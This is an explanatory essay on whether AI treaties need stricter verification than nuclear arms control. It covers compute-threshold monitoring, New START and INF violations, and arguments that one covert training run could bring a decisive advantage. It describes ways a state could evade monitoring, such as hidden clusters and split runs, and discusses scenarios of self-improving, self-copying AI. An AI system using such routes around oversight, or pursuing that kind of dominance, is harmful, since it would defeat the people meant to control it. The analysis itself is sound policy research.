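# Should Agreements on AI Be Verified to a Higher Standard than Nuclear Arms Control?

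## What is a verification standard, and what would it apply to in AI?

An arms control agreement limits what its parties may build, test or deploy. Each party must judge whether the others are complying, usually without being able to see everything they do. The United States and the Soviet Union struggled with this problem for most of the Cold War, and their nuclear treaties remain the main source of experience with it. Researchers and some officials now discuss similar agreements for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They disagree about how reliably and how soon hidden violations would have to be detected before a state could prudently sign.

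Monitoring means collecting evidence, such as satellite photographs, seismograph readings, inspectors' notes and electricity records. Verification means judging from all the available evidence whether a party is keeping the agreement. A seismograph can register a tremor, but a government has to judge whether it was a nuclear test, and whether one small test is reason enough to leave a treaty. However much engineers improve monitoring, governments must still decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable.

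### The three parts of a standard

A verification standard sets how large a violation monitors must catch, how likely they must be to catch it, and how soon they must do so. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control history implies for AI, Daley (2026) asks the same three questions about any limit on AI training.

None of the three means much without the others. Suppose that monitors have a one-in-ten chance each month of discovering a certain secret facility, independent of other months. The detection probability is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent, over six months and about 72 per cent over a year. A claim that a treaty offers "72 per cent detection" is therefore meaningless without the period. It also needs the kind of facility, since a smaller one would probably take longer to find.

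The time limit matters because the other side needs timely warning, meaning detection early enough to prevent or offset the violator's gain. If a violation takes ten years to produce an advantage, finding it in the third year may be adequate, but if it takes two months, the same monitoring system would detect it too late.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three inspections a year, and the Americans were asking for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, but the number mattered because each inspection would give the inspecting government a chance to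 spy as well as reassurance.

Some invented figures show what was at issue. Suppose seismographs leave 50 tremors a year unexplained, inspectors choose among them at random, and a visit always reveals a secret test if there was one. Three inspections then have a 6 per cent chance of exposing a single secret test, and seven have a 14 per cent chance. Larger violations are easier to catch, so with five secret tests the chances of exposing at least one rise to about 28 and 55 per cent. This arithmetic cannot settle whether 55 per cent is enough, because that depends on how much five secret tests would be worth to the side conducting them and how much it would fear exposure.

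Daley accordingly treats both quotas as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept, rather than as technical findings. Technical evidence still narrowed the range of sensible answers, since instruments have detection limits, evasion costs money, and false alarms occur at measurable rates. But the evidence left room for argument. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called cavity decoupling. The effect was real, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces an evader would leave. Opponents of a ban could adopt the assumptions most favourable to the cheat, while supporters could emphasise how hard the technique would be to carry out.

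The negotiators never resolved their difference, and the treaty they signed later in 1963 left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

### Training, compute, weights and inference

Developers produce a modern AI model by training it. They pass vast amounts of text, images and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, and a program repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to improve the outputs. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. A frontier training run is one that produces a model at least as capable as the best existing models.

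At the end of a training run, the developer has the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them like any other file. Running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Inference also takes compute, though a single answer takes a tiny fraction of what training took.

Training a large AI model is much easier to monitor than the finished model. A large run needs thousands of advanced chips in networked halls, along with a lot of electricity and cooling, and the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Daley calls such a run a reasonably visible industrial event that can generate evidence before the model is complete. Once training ends, the model's weights fit on portable storage. An inspector who finds an illegal missile can have it destroyed, but if an inspector finds an illegal computing cluster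 a week after training has ended, the weights may already have been moved elsewhere.

### An agreement to declare large training runs

Standards are easier to compare using a single example. Daley sets out an imaginary agreement between the United States and China as a deliberately demanding reference case. Each country must declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set number of calculations, known as the compute threshold. A run above the threshold is lawful only if its developer has declared it and it is monitored. The agreement does not cap capability, so both countries may keep building stronger models, but each gets warning of what the other is doing.

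In a simplified two-country version, each country's law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. A jointly governed technical secretariat would receive a narrow selection of those records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If it found a discrepancy, it could request managed access, meaning a visit under rules that protect unrelated secrets. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences would be. A real system would also need the cooperation of other countries that host chips or sell cloud computing.

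If the threshold were 10²⁶ calculations and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days, and one of 10,000 would need about 289 days. A covert project, meaning AI development that a party hides in breach of an agreement, could therefore use the smaller cluster, which is easier to hide but has to stay hidden ten times as long.

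Suppose the two governments adopt a standard that requires monitors to have a 90 per cent chance of discovering any undeclared run of at least twice the threshold within 30 days of its start. The larger cluster would need about 58 days for a run of that size, so monitors who met the deadline would discover it by about the halfway point, with time left to object. If the deadline were 90 days, the same run could finish a month before anyone noticed. The slower cluster would need about 19 months, so either deadline would leave time to object.

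A violator could evade the threshold by hiding a cluster, which the other parties would have to detect, or by splitting a run among several firms or countries. In a split run, no single site may exceed the limit, so the parties would need a rule for adding the pieces together. As training becomes more efficient, a run that stays lawfully below the threshold may yield a model of the kind the parties meant to watch for. Developers can also get new abilities from an existing model by using more compute for inference. The threshold is therefore an imperfect indicator of capability, and the parties would have to revise it.

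One reason not to demand the highest standard that technology allows is that monitoring exposes more than violations. One cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site holds, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are running. That information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Cryptographic methods might let hardware attest to how it has been used without disclosing the details, but Daley considers it still conjecture whether they would work against a determined state.

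The example also depends on both governments wanting warning more than secrecy. That is plausible if neither expects a short lead to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

### The two positions

The argument for a stricter standard than nuclear arms control is that a violator could gain far more. If one side hid a few extra warheads, the other could still retaliate with the nuclear weapons that survived an attack, known as its second-strike force. On this view, a single hidden training run might produce a model that accelerates further AI research or penetrates a rival's military networks. That could give its owner a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals before they can catch up or retaliate. Because model weights are so easy to copy, discovering the run later would not undo the gain. If a single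 missed violation can settle the contest between great powers, a detection probability that was acceptable in a missile treaty is far too low. Detection would have to be nearly certain and come before the run ended.

Those who would accept the tolerances of ordinary arms control doubt that one training run matters so much. They expect capability to build up gradually, through many runs and a great deal of engineering between them. They also expect diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others, to shrink leads. A covert project might then gain its owner some months, which the other side could make up after noticing. The violator would have to keep cheating to stay ahead, and each further run would give monitors another chance to detect it. On this view, detection only needs to be likely, provided that it comes before the gains have accumulated, and a government that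 insisted on near certainty might lose a useful agreement.

### US–China talks in 2026

No agreement like the one in the example exists, but the US and China have begun to talk. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of discussions on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out American export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

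Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred name for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. Beijing confirmed both the next day, calling the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both statements. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

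The agenda for the next session, due in November, was modest. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary previewing it, listed a shared classification of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider role for other countries. It did not mention verifying training runs. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the United States also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

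Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi called for joint work against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the account does not mention an understanding on military decisions (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither government had explained how the understanding would work by 28 November, when Udinmwen (2026) wrote about it in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge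 of military AI*.

Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published on the 24th about what the two countries should discuss next, still described the coming session of the dialogue as set for November. No report of a separate session had emerged by early December.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, a different document with a similar name, concerns AI laboratories and does not bind China. It provides for internal safety controls and outside audits, but Mahmood (2026) notes in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that nothing in it legally compels the signatories to act. Mahmood also reports that American policymakers want to extend their country's lead by up to two years before negotiating an AI agreement with Beijing.

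So far, the two governments have promised to talk, to warn each other of incidents and, by Bessent's account, to keep people involved in major military decisions. Neither has accepted a limit on training or a duty to declare training runs, and they have not yet negotiated a verification standard for either. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

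## Why could nuclear arms control tolerate some undetected cheating?

The United States and the Soviet Union could sign nuclear treaties knowing that some violations might go undetected, because a few hidden warheads would not have threatened either side's second-strike force. How much cheating they could tolerate depended on how many weapons a treaty allowed and where each side kept them.

### How retaliation survives an attack

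Assured retaliation means a country can absorb the heaviest nuclear attack its rival could launch and still inflict damage the rival would find unacceptable. A rival that knows this has little reason to attack. Extra warheads would change that only if they could destroy weapons that would otherwise have survived.

Missiles in underground silos are the easiest to attack because they never move. An attacker would normally aim two warheads at each silo, since one may fail or miss. If each warhead independently has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo, the pair has a 96 per cent chance. Extra warheads would therefore let an attacker threaten more silos, about one for every two warheads.

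Submarines at sea survive because the attacker does not know where they are. A ballistic missile has to be aimed at a particular point, so having more missiles does not help an attacker who does not know where to aim. Missiles on road-mobile launchers are partly protected in the same way. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher, which then drives for two hours at 50 kilometres an hour before the attacking warheads arrive. It could be anywhere within 100 kilometres of where it was photographed. If one warhead destroys any launcher within five kilometres, covering the whole circle would take at least 400 warheads. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, but the attacker would probably still need many warheads to destroy one missile.

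It took years to build forces like these. In an essay reproduced by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that deterrence in the 1960s would be "the product of sustained intelligent effort and hard choices". Thomas Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, recalled that the United States spent a couple of decades getting its forces' vulnerability under control. It put bombers on airborne alert, abandoned its early Atlas and Titan missiles, and spread out its Minuteman silos so that no single weapon could destroy more than one. Treaty negotiators could later accept imperfect monitoring partly because the armed forces had already made their weapons less vulnerable.

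### 155 hidden warheads under New START

New START, in force from 2011 until February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017), every warhead on a deployed long-range missile counted towards the limit, and each heavy bomber counted as one. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the United States planned to keep 420 silo missiles with one warhead each, 60 bombers, and 240 submarine missiles. At the full limit, that left about 1,070 warheads for the submarines.

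Suppose Russia had secretly deployed another 155 warheads, a tenth more than the treaty allowed. By aiming two at each silo, Russia could have threatened at most 77 more American silos. Since each silo held one warhead, Russia would have used 154 warheads to destroy 77. The hidden warheads would not have threatened American submarines at sea. If half of the submarine warheads were at sea, about 535 would have survived even if Russia had destroyed every silo, bomber and submarine in port.

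Even 77 silos overstates the gain, because Russia could already have aimed two warheads at each of the 420 silos using 840 of its permitted 1,550. An extra 155 warheads would have raised its reserve from 710 to 865. A Russian planner might have valued a larger reserve, but it would not have reduced what the Americans could fire back.

Robert Gates, then US Secretary of Defense, made the same judgement in a letter printed in *Senate Executive Report 111-6*. He wrote that extra Russian warheads would have "little or no effect" on the American ability to retaliate, and that submarines at sea would survive however many warheads Russia had. The United States could also respond by putting more submarines and bombers on alert and loading more warheads onto existing missiles. *A Contentious New START* (Manzo, 2010) called the survivable force a passive hedge, because it required no reaction, and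 the spare loading capacity an active one. The United States therefore did not have to detect a violation before Russia completed it, as long as it had time to load more warheads before the imbalance mattered.

Inspectors also had a reasonable chance of noticing cheating. Extra warheads would have had to sit on missiles that came back to base for maintenance. According to the Senate report, the host had to stop removing missiles and other large items within an hour of inspectors naming a base. Each missile had its own identification number, so repeated visits could reveal that some launchers were away suspiciously often. The committee found it hard to believe that Russia, with its low production rates, could field a covert force large enough to matter.

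At a Senate hearing in 2010, John McCain asked what the point of a treaty was if cheating had no consequences. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, answered that cheating would have an effect but that significant cheating would be detected. Supporters also valued the information the treaty provided. Manzo quotes seven former commanders of US strategic forces, who expected "greater predictability about Russian strategic forces" and therefore better decisions about US forces. Even if Russia might exceed the limit by a tenth, American planners would not have had to prepare for a Russian force twice the permitted size.

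Keith Payne, another critic, objected that every administration since the 1960s had wanted its nuclear forces to be able to devastate an attacker, but also to give the president flexible options and reassure allies. On that view, cheating could do harm long before it threatened America's ability to retaliate.

### The same cheating under a cap of ten, or of zero

Ten hidden warheads under a cap of 1,550 would threaten five silos. Suppose instead that a treaty allowed each side only ten missiles, each with one warhead and at a known site. If every warhead again had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, an attacker that had kept to the treaty would have to fire its whole arsenal for an 11 per cent chance of destroying all ten enemy missiles (0.8¹⁰).

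An attacker with ten hidden warheads has twenty in all. It could aim two at each site, which raises the chance of destroying all ten sites to 66 per cent (0.96¹⁰). It could also fire ten, expect two enemy missiles to survive, and keep the other ten to deter their use. Either course would be a terrible gamble, and the first would carry a one-in-three chance of nuclear retaliation. But the rival would know that a government that already expected war might be tempted.

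The hidden warheads would gain much less if the victim kept its ten on submarines at sea. With so small a force, though, it might have only one submarine on patrol, and an accident or a lucky detection could then remove its whole deterrent. (Whether AI could make submarines easier to find is a separate question.)

If the cap were zero, a country that hid ten warheads would have a nuclear monopoly. Its victim would have no warheads to retaliate with until it rebuilt some, so the cheater would not need to attack the victim's missiles.

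### Wiesner's curve and Schelling's nervous world

Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, argued in an essay in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960) that the minimum safe size of a deterrent force depends on how many missiles the other side could hide without serious danger of detection. Better inspection reduces that number and so permits smaller forces. The need for inspection therefore grows as arsenals shrink. Later writers drew this relation as a graph and called it the Wiesner curve.

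In a simple case, each side has N permitted missiles at known sites, each with one warhead, and the cheater hides H more. If the cheater fires everything, and two warheads always destroy one missile, it destroys (N + H)/2 of the victim's missiles. The victim keeps N − (N + H)/2 = (N − H)/2. To be sure of R survivors, the victim needs the cap, N, to be at least 2R + H.

Under a cap of 1,550 warheads, a country that wants 100 to survive a first strike could tolerate a rival hiding 1,350 extra warheads, even without submarines of its own. Under a cap of ten, a country that wants four to survive could tolerate only two hidden warheads. In 1960 Wiesner judged that if inspectors relied on physical evidence of past production, estimates of a country's nuclear stockpile would be uncertain by 50 to 500 large weapons. For 100 warheads to survive, the cap would have to be at least 250 if 50 weapons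 were hidden, and at least 700 if 500 were. Missiles at sea would allow lower caps, because the attacker could not target them.

Low caps also make significant cheating harder to find, because a smaller violation is enough to matter. Wiesner pointed out that inspectors did not have to find every hidden missile. They needed a high probability of finding at least one or a few if a substantial number existed, and random sampling could provide that. If each hidden missile has an independent 2 per cent chance of discovery, inspectors have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one of 200 hidden missiles, but only an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten. Under high caps, a violation has to be large to matter, so inspectors are more likely to detect it.

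Wiesner's example shows that the amount of cheating a treaty can tolerate depends heavily on technology. He imagined 200 missiles in concrete silos and calculated that an attacker would need 1,000 missiles to have a 90 per cent chance of leaving no more than ten. If both sides were allowed 200, the cheater would have to hide 800, which Wiesner thought inspectors would easily notice. But he warned that such estimates were very sensitive to missile accuracy, which was hard to measure and would change. If missiles were accurate enough that an attacker needed only two warheads per silo, roughly 400 missiles would be enough, and the hidden force that inspectors had to detect would fall from 800 to about 200 without any change in the treaty. Wiesner also wanted to ban effective missile defences, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first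 strike.

He did not conclude that disarmament was hopeless. He suggested starting with perhaps 200 to 500 missiles on each side and reducing them as inspectors gained experience. But he felt strongly that each side should keep a small nuclear force until there was considerable confidence in the inspections.

Schelling, an economist and one of the founders of nuclear strategy, considered a world without nuclear weapons in his 2009 essay. He wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and that only the fear of a whistle-blower could make hiding it risky. Safeguards try to address a version of this problem in states that have no nuclear weapons.

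Finding all the plutonium would not solve the problem, because former nuclear powers would still know how to make bombs. Schelling therefore thought one should ask how many weapons a country could have ready, and how soon, rather than whether it "has the bomb". He estimated that India might need a few weeks or less. He described "a nervous world" in which every government would have to assume during a crisis that its rivals were already rebuilding, and "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt".

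Schelling's argument depends on the first few weapons giving their owner an advantage before rivals can respond. He considered ways to weaken that advantage. Governments might make it known that they would promptly match any rearmament, or they might agree to build small arsenals together under the inspections already in place. If they could do this within days, the first country to rearm might not have time to exploit its monopoly. Schelling thought someone should work through such scenarios before governments committed to eliminating nuclear weapons, and he saw little sign that anyone was.

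### What happened when states did cheat

In the 1970s, American officials asked whether a treaty offered "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration replaced that with a supposedly stricter test, "effective" verification. The arms control negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification as detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit (Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

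The radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia is the best-known Soviet violation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences and required both countries to place large early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward. An inland radar might have helped guide interceptors for a nationwide defence. In the early 1980s the United States discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar under construction, more than 450 miles from the nearest border.

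*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes the dispute that followed. American officials raised the matter in 1983, and Soviet officials insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Three members of Congress visited in 1987 and doubted that explanation. Mikhail Gorbachev did not agree to dismantle the radar until September 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), there was no evidence of work starting until the following May, about seven years after the first complaint.

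The violation seems to have had almost no military effect. Some experts at the time feared a greater one, and a press report, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, described a belief that the radar could coordinate attacks on incoming warheads. Podvig and Woolf judge it unsuitable for that role, and they think the United States would not have needed any specific military response. According to the Senate's New START report, the Soviet Union chose the site because of the cost of building and running the radar in a permitted place.

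The radar mattered a great deal politically. The US government declared new nuclear agreements "impossible" until the Soviets levelled it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Reagan administration had its own reasons to press the issue, since it was promoting a missile defence programme that was incompatible with the ABM Treaty. But Gorbachev wanted a treaty to reduce long-range missiles, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze defended dismantling the radar as "saving the ABM treaty" and opening the way to that agreement (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The two countries signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START, in 1991.

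In that case the Americans found the violation while the Soviets were still building. They were slower to notice some Soviet-made SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23s. The United States first learned of the missiles in Eastern Europe in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying some. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had 72 in total. Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect, but Washington concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty's elimination rules.

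Hafemeister, who had worked on the treaties as a Senate staff member, notes that the 72 missiles equalled about 4 per cent of the 1,846 that the Soviets did destroy. He adds that the United States had a comparable arrangement with West Germany, which it had preferred not to discuss in the negotiations. The administration kept pressing for the 72 missiles to be destroyed but declined to hold up START over them.

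The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)* reports that Russia began covertly developing the 9M729, a cruise missile with a range of 2,500 kilometres, in the mid-2000s and started flight tests in 2008. Treaty inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on satellites and other national intelligence.

The treaty also had a loophole that allowed tests of sea-launched and air-launched cruise missiles from fixed launchers on land. According to the American account, Russia tested the 9M729 over long distances from a fixed launcher and over shorter distances from the mobile launcher later used to deploy it. The treaty prohibited that combination, but proving a violation meant showing that both sets of tests had used the same missile.

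The United States first raised the matter with Russia in 2013, five years after testing had reportedly begun, and made its accusation public in 2014. It did not name the missile until late 2017 or describe the violation publicly until November 2018, when the missile was already in service. Russia denied the accusation and made counter-accusations. The United States then withdrew from the treaty, which ended in August 2019, eleven years after the first reported tests.

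The 9M729 did little to weaken America's ability to retaliate, because it could not reach American silos from Russian soil or threaten submarines at sea. But it was mobile and could reach much of Europe. Payne's point about reassuring allies matters here, because a violation that barely affects the balance between two superpowers may still worry the countries between them.

### Do small violations wear treaties down?

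Critics of a tolerant standard argue that military significance is too narrow a test, because small violations can destroy confidence in a treaty or add up. The Heritage Foundation warned in *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) that incremental violations could alter the military balance. Ten violations of 155 warheads each would double a force of 1,550, but each violation would give monitors another chance to detect cheating. If they had only a 20 per cent chance of catching each one, independently, they would have an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one. Accumulation is therefore a reason to keep watching for small violations and to treat a series of them as one large violation.

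Arithmetic is less help in answering the political objection that a government which tolerates every small breach may lead its rival to think larger ones are safe. In a paper on New START, the Arms Control Association (2010) argued that weak verification had encouraged violations in the past and made it harder to respond to them appropriately. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that the United States kept to New START's limits until the treaty expired, and apparently afterwards, despite Russian violations and Russia's "suspension" of the treaty in 2023. But the United States could safely keep to the limits because it still had enough survivable weapons to retaliate.

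The political damage from a violation had little to do with its military significance. Podvig and Woolf describe Russia's RS-24 missile, which was essentially an existing single-warhead missile modified to carry several warheads. START did not allow adding warheads to an existing type like this. The change let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have, which was arguably a more significant breach than the Krasnoyarsk radar. But neither Russia nor the United States wanted a dispute. They agreed that Russia would mark the new missile's container with a red box, and no formal complaint followed.

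Podvig and Woolf conclude that the outcome of such disputes depends mainly on whether both governments still want the agreement. Gorbachev needed START, whereas Russia had previously expressed reservations about the INF Treaty and the Trump administration was sceptical of arms control in general. Panda and McKeon (2026) likewise find, in *Trust, but P(verify)*, that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political.

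Better monitoring might still have helped. The United States knew about the 9M729 but never gave Russia the evidence that the two sets of tests involved the same missile. Inspections might have given both sides facts to discuss, as the congressional visit did at Krasnoyarsk, or deterred the programme. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear monitoring systems, including those of START, New START and, while its inspections lasted, the INF Treaty. That record cannot include undiscovered violations, and the United States learned of the SS-23s only because East Germany announced them.

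Concern about erosion justifies monitoring for smaller violations than Nitze's definition requires, but it is a weaker argument for near-certain or immediate detection. The ABM Treaty survived a seven-year dispute over a radar because neither side's ability to retaliate was in danger during that time.

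## Why might a single hidden training run be decisive?

People who want a stricter standard for AI fear that a hidden training run could give whoever conducted it a decisive advantage, leaving no time for a dispute as long as the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this kind of advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people.

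Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a technological or other lead big enough for complete world domination. A government weighing a treaty would also worry about a smaller lead that let a rival impose its will in a few major disputes. Either kind of advantage depends on how advanced the other side is. An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decisive strategic advantage*, points out that a technology capable of dominating the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same point about AI, that a very advanced system might be decisive against a country with today's models but not against one whose models are only slightly behind.

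The case that one hidden run could be decisive has five premises:

1. A covert run can produce a model well beyond anything rivals have.
2. Copies of the model can speed up further AI research, so the lead grows.
3. The violator can turn the lead into military, cyber or economic power.
4. It can do this before rivals respond.
5. Rivals would find the result very hard to reverse.

If all five hold, the other side could lose everything by failing to detect one training run. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar chain of reasoning among people who expect AI to bring dominance.

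The conclusion holds only if all five premises are true. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 17 per cent (0.7⁵). But the premises tend to be true or false together. If AI research suddenly became much faster, for example, the lead would grow, rivals would have less time, and catching up afterwards would be harder.

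### How far ahead could one run put the violator?

The first premise depends partly on what the agreement allows. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one of the strictest versions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything. Under their plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban research that advances towards superintelligence. AI in the countries that complied would stay at roughly the same level, so a violator would only have to get well past that level to gain a decisive advantage.

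A violator would find it harder to get ahead under the agreement to declare large training runs, because rivals could keep building stronger models in the open. If a rival lawfully trained on 100,000 chips while the violator hid 10,000, the violator would need methods ten times as efficient to match the rival over the same period. A stricter limit on AI therefore makes a hidden violation more valuable, much as ten hidden warheads matter more under a cap of ten than under a cap of 1,550.

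A violator with fewer chips might still pull ahead if capability rose in jumps, so that a modest amount of extra training produced a very different kind of model. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's Aaron Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. Nobody knows how much further developers can go before they reach a dangerous system. That uncertainty is a reason for caution but not evidence that a jump is coming. The leads that the best models have gained over their rivals are more direct evidence on whether capability rises in jumps.

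### Why a model is unlike a warhead

To deploy 155 hidden warheads under New START, Russia would have had to build or refurbish every one and put it on a missile, and the hundredth would have cost about as much as the first. With AI, nearly all the effort goes into producing the first copy of the weights, and further copies cost almost nothing.

Running the copies takes chips, but the violator can use the cluster that trained the model as soon as training ends. Suppose the cluster has 10,000 chips, each copy needs eight of them, and each copy works ten times as fast as a human researcher. The cluster could then run 1,250 copies, which would do the work of 12,500 people. On the same assumptions, doing the work of a million people would take 800,000 chips. Chips therefore limit how many copies can work at once, but the number could be large from the first day. *Superintelligence and the Triple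 Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AIs able to copy themselves could come to far outnumber people.

Even if inspectors shut down the cluster after training, the violator could run copies of the model on other chips, including chips the agreement allows. Scher's treaty outline would ban large training runs but let countries keep using existing models. He notes that this works only while nobody has trained a dangerous model, and that afterwards the line between permitted and banned activity would have to move.

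Inspectors would also lose an advantage they had under high nuclear caps. A violator then had to hide many missiles, and inspectors needed to find only one. A single training run may need only one hidden site. The site would be bigger than a missile and use far more power, so it should be easier to find, but inspectors would have one target instead of hundreds.

### How a lead could grow

The second premise is that a violator's model would help to build its successor. In Bostrom's account, the speed of an AI system's improvement equals the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of further progress. People supply most of the effort at first. Beyond the point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, and each improvement speeds up the next. If the difficulty stayed constant and the system supplied all the effort, its capability would grow exponentially.

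Bostrom gives an example in which the leading project is six months ahead. Each project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to the crossover, and three more to reach a strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, while its rival, which started in month six, does not reach the crossover until month 15. The rival stays six months behind throughout, but progress after the crossover is so fast that this lag becomes a large gap in capability.

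The faster AI improves, the larger the advantage a lead of a few months gives. If AI capability doubles every six months, a country with a six-month lead has systems twice as capable as its rival's. If capability starts to double every month, the same lead makes its systems 64 times as capable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive during such a period.

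The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the opposing view in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter. He observed that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

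A great power's covert project could be much larger than that. By Christiano's reasoning, a project with a $100 billion budget would need roughly a hundredfold increase. But a larger project is harder to hide. Grace adds that before the crossover, most improvement comes from outside the system, so the rest of the world is probably improving at a similar pace.

This premise is less speculative than it was when Bostrom and Christiano wrote. According to Ferguson's *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), the AI company Anthropic expressed concern in June 2026 that its models might be approaching unmanageable levels of self-improvement, and advocated a pause in AI development. But faster research does not guarantee a lasting lead, because rivals may be automating their research too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the "durable lead assumption", the belief that a temporary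 lead in speed will become a permanent strategic one.

### Turning a better model into power

Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, described one way a lead in AI could become a military lead. His testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), draws on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers.

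Such a model might produce what Mitre and Predd call a wonder weapon, a sudden capability that gives its first owner a large advantage. Their example is software so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in enemy networks that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", which would completely disable the victim's ability to retaliate in kind. The example fits the third premise well because a cyber weapon is software, so the violator would not need new factories, and the copies that did the research could also write the attack.

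Most of the other weapons in this debate would still have to be manufactured, even if a better model sped up their design. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences and billions of drones among the possibilities. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that such weapons could be produced quickly enough, given comparatively slow progress in robotics.

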